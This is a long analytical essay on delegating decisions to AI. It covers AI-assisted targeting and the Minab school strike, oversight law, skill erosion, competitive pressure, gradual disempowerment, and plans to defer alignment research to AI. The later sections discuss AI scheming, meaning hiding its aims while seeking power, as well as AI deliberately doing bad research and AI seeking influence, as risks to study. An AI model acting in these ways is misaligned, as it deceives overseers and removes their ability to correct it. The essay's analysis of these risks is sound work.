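The United States used AI to help select targets in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled command and intelligence platform, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the end of the first month, the total had reached 13,000.

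One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. A hundred people working in parallel would have had 2.4 hours for each, though in eight-hour shifts that would take 300 people. Planners had probably also prepared many of the first day's targets before the war began. The number of targets therefore doesn't show that the review was a formality. To judge that, we would need to know how many people reviewed each target, when, what they saw and how often they rejected one.

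Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised a different problem, which is that the systems generate as many potential high-value targets as possible but don't assess whether more strikes lead to victory. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with military success. If he is right, people could have reviewed every target carefully and still let the system's measure of success replace their own.

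### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that counted at least 123 children among the dead. A United Nations mission put the death toll at 157 and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

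Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that several failures had contributed to the strike, including flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates this, since AI was only one of the reported causes. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, says the basic problem was a military record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed.

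Responsibility for the strike remains in dispute. Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* that in July President Trump rejected evidence of US responsibility as "AI". The military has not officially accepted responsibility either. It opened an inquiry in March but had not released the findings by late November. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision.

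Petraeus may well be right, but that would show only who had formal authority. That person had real authority only if they could have found out that the site was a school and stopped the strike. If the reports about the outdated record are accurate, even rereading it for 2.4 hours might not have revealed the error, while a recent satellite image might have revealed it in minutes.

People can make the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and American officials blamed outdated maps and a faulty targeting process. AI could make such mistakes more common if it lets forces act on old records faster than anyone can update them, but it could also help find outdated records. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after the school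 strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Using AI this way means people delegate part of the checking too.

### Who takes the blame

The person who signs a decision may take the blame for it even if they had little influence over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *From Tool to Agent* found a milder version of this in finance, where an AI system in effect made the decision and workers had to explain it to customers.

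Aghion and Tirole note that legal specialists increasingly support making liability depend partly on real authority. On this view, a director who supervises a few activities should be more liable for each than one who supervises many. By the same logic, a reviewer who has 86 seconds per target would be less responsible than the commander who set that pace.

Blaming the AI can also protect people who deserve blame. People, not software, decided to cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian deaths. When an organisation has a nominal reviewer and an AI system, its leaders can blame either one for a process they designed.

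### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could have an official sign each decision and argue that a human made it. The law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that the article "has a big hole" for tools like RisCanvi, whose results officials consider but don't have to follow. An inmate would find it hard to appeal against a RisCanvi result, because judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker.

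The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced a score for her. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This standard comes close to a legal test of real authority because it depends on what determines the outcome as well as who signs.

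A 95% acceptance rate may not be enough to meet that test, because an official who checks every case and usually agrees could have the same rate, and the court did not set a percentage. Police and prison decisions also mostly fall under a separate EU directive with a similar rule, so it is unclear how far the judgment helps someone with a VioGén or RisCanvi score.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as policing and credit scoring. The Act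 doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't apply to a European equivalent of Maven.

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the Act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Aghion and Tirole's theory, this could help less than expected, because when several superiors share the benefit of checking, each has a reason to leave the work to the others. But if one person can do only a little checking, a second may still add a lot.

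It is doubtful that overseers can do what such laws ask of them. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't perform the role these policies give them. He also argued that such policies can do harm by making governments' use of flawed algorithms seem legitimate. *El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study that covers both VioGén and RisCanvi, similarly concludes that the AI Act's oversight duty is ineffective in practice, but most of that duty doesn't apply yet, so this is more a prediction than a finding. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that making overseers aware of automation bias may help less than giving them prompt feedback and a reason to find errors, and later proposals for keeping oversight real build on similar ideas.

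### When overriding makes things worse

Some people think officials should override AI less often, because their own choices are frequently worse. The best-known evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, who combined 106 experiments in 2024. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve on both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

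Shaw and Nave's results fit this pattern. Their chatbot was right about half the time, so someone who copied every answer would have scored about 50%. People alone scored 46%, and those with access to the chatbot scored about 51%, slightly better than either. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have scored 69%, while someone who copied every answer would have scored 95%. Shaw and Nave point out that surrendering to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

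It is hard for a reviewer to improve on a very accurate system. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors. In 1,000 decisions, the reviewer corrects 40 of the 50 errors. But if they also reverse more than 40 of the 950 right decisions, about 4%, there will be more wrong decisions than if they had not intervened. A council that cared only about the number of right decisions might reasonably tell this reviewer to stop.

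This calculation treats every error as equally bad. If approving a wrong target is 20 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the same reviewer could reject up to 84% of the right targets and still do more good than harm. Reviewers who catch a system's worst errors can therefore be valuable even if they make it less accurate overall, but average accuracy in an experiment doesn't show whether they catch those errors.

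Experiments like these also need a correct answer to score people against. When an official overrides a bus stop closure because the neighbourhood has already lost its library and its clinic, there is no correct answer to check that decision against. The official may be applying a goal that the council never gave the system. If reviewers stop overriding the system because they are usually wrong about facts, they may also stop correcting its goals.

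Formal authority matters even when it has little effect on current decisions, because the people who hold it can start using it again. A council that has approved every bus plan from an AI system for years can decide to investigate more, ask for evidence and begin to overrule the system again. It doesn't need anyone's permission, but it needs people who can still judge a bus plan and a way to run the buses if it rejects one.

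## Why delegation is hard to reverse

A council that has delegated its buses to AI can run them itself again only if it has capable planners and the money to employ them, and if the residents who want the change have enough influence to get it. All three can shrink while the council delegates, and losing one tends to speed up the loss of the others.

### Skills that fade without practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation erodes operators' skills in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about automatic controls in industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the system and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching a system for more than about half an hour if little happens. The failures are rare and unusually hard, and the operator has to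 handle them without the daily practice of running the plant by hand.

This problem may not show among the first operators of an automated plant, because they learned the job before it was automated, but their successors lack that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which need people to step in least often, may need the most spending on training. A council would find that spending hard to justify for planners who almost never have to intervene.

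Some skills last longer than others without practice. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. This is worrying for people who delegate to AI, because they mostly hand over thinking.

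The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after it.

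This doesn't prove that the doctors had lost skill. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a lower share than without it in the first. AI usually helps doctors find more, so something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, had probably changed too.

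If the loss of skill is real, it makes AI harder to give up even where patients benefit from it. A 2024 review of 44 randomised trials found that doctors using AI detected adenomas in about 45% of patients, compared with 37% for doctors working without it. Suppose a hospital gains those 8 points by using AI for every patient, and its doctors' unaided detection rate meanwhile falls by 6 points. Adopting AI was a good decision, but switching it off would now lower the hospital's detection rate by 14 points instead of the 8 it gained.

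The same thing can happen to the council. If its planners' typical error on the market shuttle grows from two buses to four, a system that is always off by three becomes the better choice even though it hasn't improved.

### Learning with AI

Beginners may lose more than experts, because they might never acquire the skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school math practice sessions. Some students had only their usual materials, some also had a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a version that gave hints designed with teachers and avoided giving away answers.

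| | Practice score compared with no AI | Later exam score, without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The students with the standard chatbot did better while they had it and worse once they lost it. Hints removed most of the harm, but students still learned no more than they would have without AI.

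Adults at work can have the same problem. In a trial at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use AI scored an average of 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who asked the AI to explain ideas did much better on the quiz than people who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the AI, so keener learners may simply have asked for more explanations.

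AI can also be a very good teacher. Kestin and colleagues (2025) designed an AI tutor to guide students through a problem one step at a time. They had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic in class and another at home with the tutor. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. They took the test soon after the lesson, so it didn't measure how much they remembered months later.

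Professional Go players are the best example of people who improved after AI overtook them. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Shin and colleagues (2023) used another Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The professionals played markedly better after AI became superhuman, and they also tried more new moves. Choi and colleagues found that the improvement was larger in the opening and among younger players.

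Because a program gave the ratings, players who memorised the openings a program plays most would score well without understanding them. But tournaments forbid help from AI, so they had to play the rest of the game alone. A Go professional studies with AI, competes without it, learns within hours who won and earns a living only by staying good. A planner who approves timetables has none of these reasons to practise. The Go results therefore show that people can keep their skills while using AI, but not that they will do so where nobody tests them without it.

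### Fewer beginners

An organisation can lose a skill when its experts retire and nobody has learned enough to replace them. Junior planners learn by doing easy work that someone senior checks, and AI often takes over this work first. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that training can stop before AI can do the job. If firms and students expect AI to take over a field, firms have less reason to train people in it and students have less reason to study it. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives firms another reason to use AI.

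Payroll records suggest that this may have begun in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. The study controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, but other causes are hard to rule out, such as technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations, although an average across all workers can hide a fall in entry-level hiring.

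The damage from hiring fewer beginners takes years to appear. Suppose a planning office has 40 planners, hires one a year and loses one a year to retirement after a 40-year career. A planner needs ten years of experience to overrule the AI system, so 30 of the 40 can do so. If the office stops hiring, it still has 30 planners who can overrule the system ten years later, because the last juniors have replaced those who retired. After 20 years it has 20. If it then starts hiring again at the old rate, the first recruit won't be ready for another ten years, and by then only 10 of the experienced planners are left.

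A determined council could recover faster by hiring planners from elsewhere, but not if every city had stopped training them. AI tutors like the one at Harvard might also shorten the ten years, if people still wanted to learn the job.

### Competition

Organisations usually spend more money or time when they keep people in their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investments and supplies, so companies that insist on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing but needs years to train an expert. It must also pay payroll taxes and meet minimum wages and safety standards for human workers, while few similar costs apply to AI. Governments could reduce this last advantage because it comes from the law.

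Competition can push companies into delegating even if all of them would rather not. Suppose two parcel companies each value having human dispatchers at $3 million a year. If only one delegates dispatching to AI, it takes $5 million a year in profit from the other and comes out $2 million ahead. The other then delegates too, to win back its $5 million. Now neither has an advantage, and each has lost something it valued at $3 million a year. If only one company brought its dispatchers back, it would regain the $3 million but lose $5 million to its rival.

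In this example, both companies would be better off under a rule that required them to keep their dispatchers. Their customers might object to the rule, since delegation could make deliveries cheaper. The pressure to delegate also has limits, because if the companies valued their dispatchers at $6 million, neither would delegate, whatever the other did.

A company that keeps people on work its rivals delegate to AI loses ground at a rate that depends on how much this slows its growth. If it grows 5 percentage points a year more slowly than its rivals, its size relative to theirs halves in about 14 years. If the gap is 1 point, halving takes about 70 years, which leaves a lot of time for customers, owners or governments to change the rules.

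Relying on people for decisions can also make a company harder to trade with. Critch and Russell's 2023 classification of AI risks, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, describes a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to deal with one another because they close deals faster. A company that needs two days to get a manager's signature might then lose suppliers as well as customers. Human traders are already too slow to take part in some financial markets, where programs buy and sell within thousandths of a second.

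Governments compete too, especially in war. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 study of states by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". But many institutions face much weaker pressure. A court doesn't lose its cases to a faster court in the next country, and a city whose buses cost 5% more than its neighbour's doesn't go out of business. So the claim that anyone who resists will eventually be displaced is much more convincing for traders, manufacturers and armies than for courts and councils. A council gives in to the pressure mostly when its budget is tight, and it is freer than a company to decide that human planners are worth the money.

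### When institutions stop needing people

Even if people have the skill to take decisions back, they may lack the power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and businesses serve people partly because they need them, and that AI could remove this need. They call the result gradual disempowerment, and they make the argument in six claims:

1. People influence the large systems they live in, such as economies and governments, and these systems broadly give people what they want. Nothing guarantees that they always will.
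2. Two things keep the systems in line with human wishes. People act deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems rely on human work and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
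5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse.
6. If the systems go wrong together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

People have influence because others need them, which is easy to overlook because it has been true in every society. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses make what ordinary people want largely because those people have wages to spend.

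States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In August 1991, leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered elite troops to seize the Russian parliament. Commanders and soldiers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an automated police force or army would not refuse. They also compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to a "rentier state", which relies on income such as oil revenue and has less reason to listen to its citizens.

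The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano expected machine learning to make people much better at achieving what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, without making them equally good at achieving what they want, such as less crime. Society would gradually come to pursue easily measured goals, and people would lose the ability to correct its course. Christiano also described AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and might cause sudden breakdowns. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on such systems, because in their account ordinary people and institutions can bring about the loss of control by following their own incentives.

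### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People get richer, but AI makes more and more of the decisions about what to produce | AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many can't afford necessities |
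| Culture | Human art thrives in a niche, while AI makes and selects most of what people read and watch | People can't understand the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but votes change little | People can't understand the law, and the state treats them as a nuisance or a threat |

Kulveit and colleagues cite Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of relative loss in culture. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists produce and share more work than before, but their cultures have little influence on the surrounding states.

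Relative disempowerment closely resembles the passenger condition. Kulveit and colleagues think it could lead to absolute disempowerment, because people with little influence would find it hard to protect their share of land, energy and food.

### A loop through the economy, state and culture

Suppose freight companies replace their dispatchers with AI and then their drivers. Less money goes to wages and more to the companies' owners. The companies spend some of that money lobbying the government for a law that lets AI certify the safety of the trucks it drives. The government now collects less income tax from drivers and more tax from the companies, so it has a stronger reason to agree.

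The companies also advertise, sponsor events and buy media outlets. Fewer people know anyone who drives for a living, and human driving comes to seem reckless. Voters accept the new law, which makes it cheaper to replace the remaining drivers, and the companies have more money for the next campaign.

People might try to break this loop by having the state tax the companies and pay everyone an income, which would solve the immediate problem of poverty. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would make people dependent on the state just as the state came to need them less. This would shift economic power from citizens to the state.

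The loss of skill and the pressure of competition reinforce each other. As experienced dispatchers retire, keeping people involved in decisions costs more, and a company that does so falls further behind its competitors. Companies under pressure cut training first, because this saves money immediately while the harm takes longer to appear. People whose work is no longer needed also have less power to demand rules that would relieve the pressure. Officials may go on approving decisions they no longer understand, so the loss of skill may not become apparent until somebody tries to overrule the system.

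The total loss from a loop like this can level off. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence in the economy, and each loss causes a further loss half as large elsewhere. The losses are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they add up to 20. If each loss causes another that is 90% as large, they add up to 100. The losses continue until nothing is left only if each one causes another at least as large. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways for one loss to cause another but do not estimate how strong any of them is.

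Their own historical example, the tobacco industry, shows that such loops can break. For decades, the industry used its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. But medical evidence, lawsuits, taxes and advertising bans eventually prevailed, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022. This took half a century, and millions of people died in the meantime, but the industry did not end up in control. Someone defending the loop argument could answer that the people who fought tobacco still had jobs, votes and expertise that the state needed.

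### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

An AI that really pursued what its users wanted would presumably warn them if they were losing control, and could help them do something about it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is similarly optimistic about aligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that each AI system can do exactly what its user asks while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. In the parcel example, an honest AI adviser would tell each manager that keeping the dispatchers will cost the company $5 million, and that both companies would be better off if neither delegated. The managers might agree and still delegate, because the warning doesn't change what either company gains by delegating.

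The adviser could also draft an agreement between the two companies and monitor whether they kept to it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend AI delegates that represent people's interests and better tools for bargaining. Much of the disagreement is therefore about why people fail to cooperate. Aligned AI could help a great deal if they lack information, time or a trustworthy referee, but if some of them benefit from having no agreement, their own AI systems will help them prevent one.

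It also matters whose wishes the AI is aligned with. A freight company's AI might serve the company faithfully, for example by lobbying against its former drivers. If the drivers have only a cheap assistant, aligned AI may increase the company's advantage over them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, suggests that guardrails on AI models may not be enough to deal with AI replacing human labour, and that societies may also need competition policy and labour protections.

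### Whether owners and voters would keep control

People could still give AI different instructions through the companies they own and the governments they elect, but owners might not keep that power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge (2025), who argues that owning capital is not enough to keep power when the economy grows very fast. England's landed aristocrats, for example, started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs who made better use of the new technology.

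The comparison only partly fits, because the aristocrats lost power to other people and many stayed rich for generations. They also had to manage their own money or find someone who could, while an owner with aligned AI could have their money invested as well as anyone else's. But even if owners kept control, most other people might have very little say.

Voters have formal authority that doesn't depend on their jobs. Pensioners no longer work, yet politicians in many democracies take great care not to upset them. This counts against the claim that influence depends on being needed. But pensioners live among relatives and other voters who work and expect to retire one day, so their example doesn't show how a government would treat a whole population it didn't need.

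The evidence from oil states is also mixed. In 2001, Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to make countries less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of the revenue from foreign companies. Norway has had large oil revenues for half a century and is still one of the most democratic countries, but it was a democracy before it found the oil.

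If these cases are a guide, a country with strong institutions may be able to stop relying on its citizens' taxes without abandoning their interests. They are a weaker guide to a country that no longer relies on its citizens for anything, because Norway still needs people to work, staff its ministries and serve in its army.

### Whether rules can hold back competition

Societies have often stopped competitors from pushing one another into harmful practices. In 1847, Britain limited the working day for women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours, so no mill owner could undercut the others by making these employees work longer. After US share prices crashed and recovered within minutes in May 2010, regulators introduced automatic five-minute trading pauses for shares whose prices move too sharply. The pause gives people time to understand what is happening, and no trader is put at a disadvantage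 by waiting because everyone has to wait.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that rules could limit AI's influence but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. Such rules mean giving up some of the benefits of AI, and the greater the loss, the more companies gain by evading the rules. If only some countries adopt them, the strongest economies could end up in the places where people have the least influence.

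The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that countries can cooperate globally. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and it has phased out almost all of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But manufacturers found affordable substitutes for most of these chemicals, so countries gave up fairly little. Countries might also give up little by keeping people involved in court decisions, but a great deal by doing so on the battlefield, so rules requiring human involvement seem likely to last longer in courts than in war.

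Past successes also depended on people whose work others needed. Most British mill workers couldn't vote in 1847, but they could strike. If AI could run the mills, a strike would achieve little. That is a good reason to pass rules early, while people still have this leverage. Kulveit and colleagues believe it is still possible to intervene, although they say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

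### Premises that still lack support

The early steps of the argument have the most support. Businesses replace people when it is profitable, companies lobby, and at least some people learn less when AI does the work for them. The later steps rely mainly on historical comparisons and plausible reasoning.

It is unclear how much of people's influence comes from being needed and how much from laws, votes, habits and the concern those in charge have for other people. The argument implies a severe loss of influence only if most of it comes from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no outside standard for measuring how well an economy or a state serves people, so nobody can yet say how far either has drifted from doing so.

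The argument also depends on the economy ceasing to serve any human being. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI systems that command a growing share of resources and devote them to goals that mean nothing to people. But if people own the AI systems and the systems obey them, the resources go to whatever the owners want, which may be unfair but is still a human purpose. The argument therefore depends on a further assumption, which could be that AI systems have goals of their own, that they come to own property, or that companies and states pursue growth and power regardless of what anyone inside them wants. The last is the most realistic because organisations sometimes behave this way already, but today their owners or members can usually change course if enough of them agree.

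Nobody has shown that the loss of human control would be permanent. A company that loses its dispatchers can train new ones, and a state that neglects its citizens can reform. Kulveit and colleagues list the point beyond which people could no longer recover as an open research question. The evidence on skill and competition supports only the weaker claim that recovery would be slow and expensive.

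### How experts rate the risk

Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts about loss of human agency as part of a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, panellists answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Panellists rated how severe a risk might be by 2030 only if they claimed expertise in it, and 127 of the 272 did so for loss of human agency.

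The experts gave loss of human agency a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. Still, loss of human agency ranked outside the top five risks for average severity and outside the five that the whole panel most often chose as a top concern.

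The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation, in which a few groups gain control through AI, at 18% without new precautions and 11% with them. For competitive dynamics, which in this study meant a race to develop and deploy AI, their estimates were 16.6% and 7%. The experts therefore seem to think that precautions can reduce competitive pressure, although Saeri and colleagues note that risks with high ratings also had the most room to fall.

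The scale may understate a slow loss of control. A society whose people live comfortably but no longer decide its future might have no unusual deaths or financial losses to count, and five years is a short time for a process that could take decades. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture catastrophic harm from attacks than from gradual social change.

Other features of the study probably push the figures up. The panellists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. The category was also so broad that the rating combines quite different fears. One panellist cited suicides linked to emotional reliance on AI as a reason to expect severe harm, while another named gradual disempowerment. The rating can't count as independent support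 for the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because at least some of the panel already knew it.

The panellists' comments are more informative about reversal than the numbers are. One expected people to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they would not be able to "just turn it off" and find out what had gone wrong. The same panellist thought the risk would be badly neglected over the next five years, even though the best chances to avoid the worst outcomes might all come in that period.

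## Letting AI manage the development of later AI

Some researchers hope that AI will help people keep control by working out how to make more capable AI systems safe. This is an unusual problem to delegate because its solution affects so many later decisions. If the council let its planning system design its own replacement, any flaw in the new system's aims could affect every roster, timetable and bus stop it planned.

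### Why researchers expect to need AI's help

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research. Carlsmith thinks that safely building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, may take a huge amount of work. People may also have little time to do it if AI starts doing most of the research that makes AI more capable, because human researchers are slow and scarce by comparison.

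Suppose the safety work would take 3,000 researcher-years and 300 people in the world can do it, so they would need ten years. If companies are going to build superintelligence in two years, people have to slow the companies down or speed up the research. A thousand AI researchers as good as those people, each working 30 times as fast, would need about five weeks, provided the work can be split evenly among them and none of them has to wait for experiments.

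Carlsmith's goal is an intermediate step, the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an idea that goes back to the alignment researcher Jan Leike. This would be AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith argues that it can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence alone, they could also build the MVP and then have its help with the rest. With that help, they might also succeed where they would have failed alone.

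People may still be unable to build the MVP, and Carlsmith lists many ways they could fail. The field is young and has few good examples to train AI on, companies may not invest enough, and an AI might deliberately do bad work. Most of the essay is about another difficulty, that people may be unable to tell whether the research is any good.

In some alignment research, as in ordinary science, people can test predictions by experiment. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this part. Other work is conceptual, such as deciding whether an argument that a system is safe covers all the dangers that matter. People can only evaluate this work by thinking and arguing about it, and experts often still disagree. Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to improve how people judge the conceptual work. For example, AI systems could run thousands of experiments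 on whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they can't.

People can judge research they can't evaluate directly by looking at its source. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can check the authors' reputations and other physicists' reviews. But Carlsmith points out that people usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, and may have much less evidence that an AI is.

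People could automate the research without deferring to AI, by evaluating the work as the AI produces it and stepping in only when they find a problem. Carlsmith uses the term "hand-off" for a later stage, when people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the research is good or safe.

### Greenblatt's plan for deference

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers how people might get through that later stage. Under full deference, AI would do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors. It would also deal with outside dangers, such as bioweapons and rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. People would trust it with everything and be in serious trouble if it turned out to seek power for itself.

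Greenblatt thinks this is probably the best option if people are in a great rush, but that it would be hugely risky and that having more time would be much better. Deference can also be partial. If AI were trustworthy on everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until a later system was ready. Greenblatt doesn't expect such arrangements to last, because human thinking could soon become too slow to compete.

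The plan is to defer to AI that is only slightly more capable than the job requires. The required level might be about that of top human experts. More capable AI would be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme, meaning to hide its real aims while it seeks power. Greenblatt worries that companies will put off preparing for deference while making AI more capable, because deferring to AI sounds scarier than building it.

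Greenblatt hopes that an imperfect but good enough first system would make its successor more aligned and wiser than itself, and that the successor would do the same. He calls the range of such starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose the first system's aims differ from people's by 4, in the units of the delegation model. After five generations, the gap shrinks to about 0.1 if each system halves it for its successor, but grows to about 10 if each widens it by 20%. So if a system's flaws make it worse at noticing flaws, it could start out close to what people want and still lead to successors that are far from it.

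Greenblatt is "pretty confident" that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it would be to reach. Anthropic seems less sure. The Decoder quotes a June 2026 report in which the company warns that, if AI builds its own successors, occasional alignment failures could compound, becoming more common and harder to understand until people can no longer control the systems.

Greenblatt wants the AI to be wise as well as clever and well-intentioned, because it would have to make decisions with little or no feedback. Wisdom and cleverness don't always go together. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very low in wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression, but it matches what most users had told Mowshowitz.

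### How much time AI would need

A careful project also needs a lead over less careful ones, because safety work takes time that a rival could use to catch up. Greenblatt expresses this delay as a tax on progress. If reaching some level of capability takes four months of research and the tax is 50%, the project needs two more months to get there safely. The tax could be negligible, or the safety work could take ten times as much effort as the rest.

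Greenblatt guesses that, with a lead of about one month, AI would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. The guess applies only if deference starts well, with a first system that isn't scheming and is good at the job, so the chance that the whole plan works must be lower.

A month may be available, but people also need part of the company's lead for their own work. If a company is three months ahead and spends ten weeks testing the first system, that system has only three weeks left. Greenblatt expects that people will have to guess how to divide the time.

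### Whether people could keep the largest decisions

Under Greenblatt's plan, people would still make the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. These are reserved decisions, which people deliberately keep for themselves even where AI could make them. The AI would also have to be corrigible, meaning that it lets the people responsible for it correct it, redirect it or shut it down, and it would have to make its successors corrigible too.

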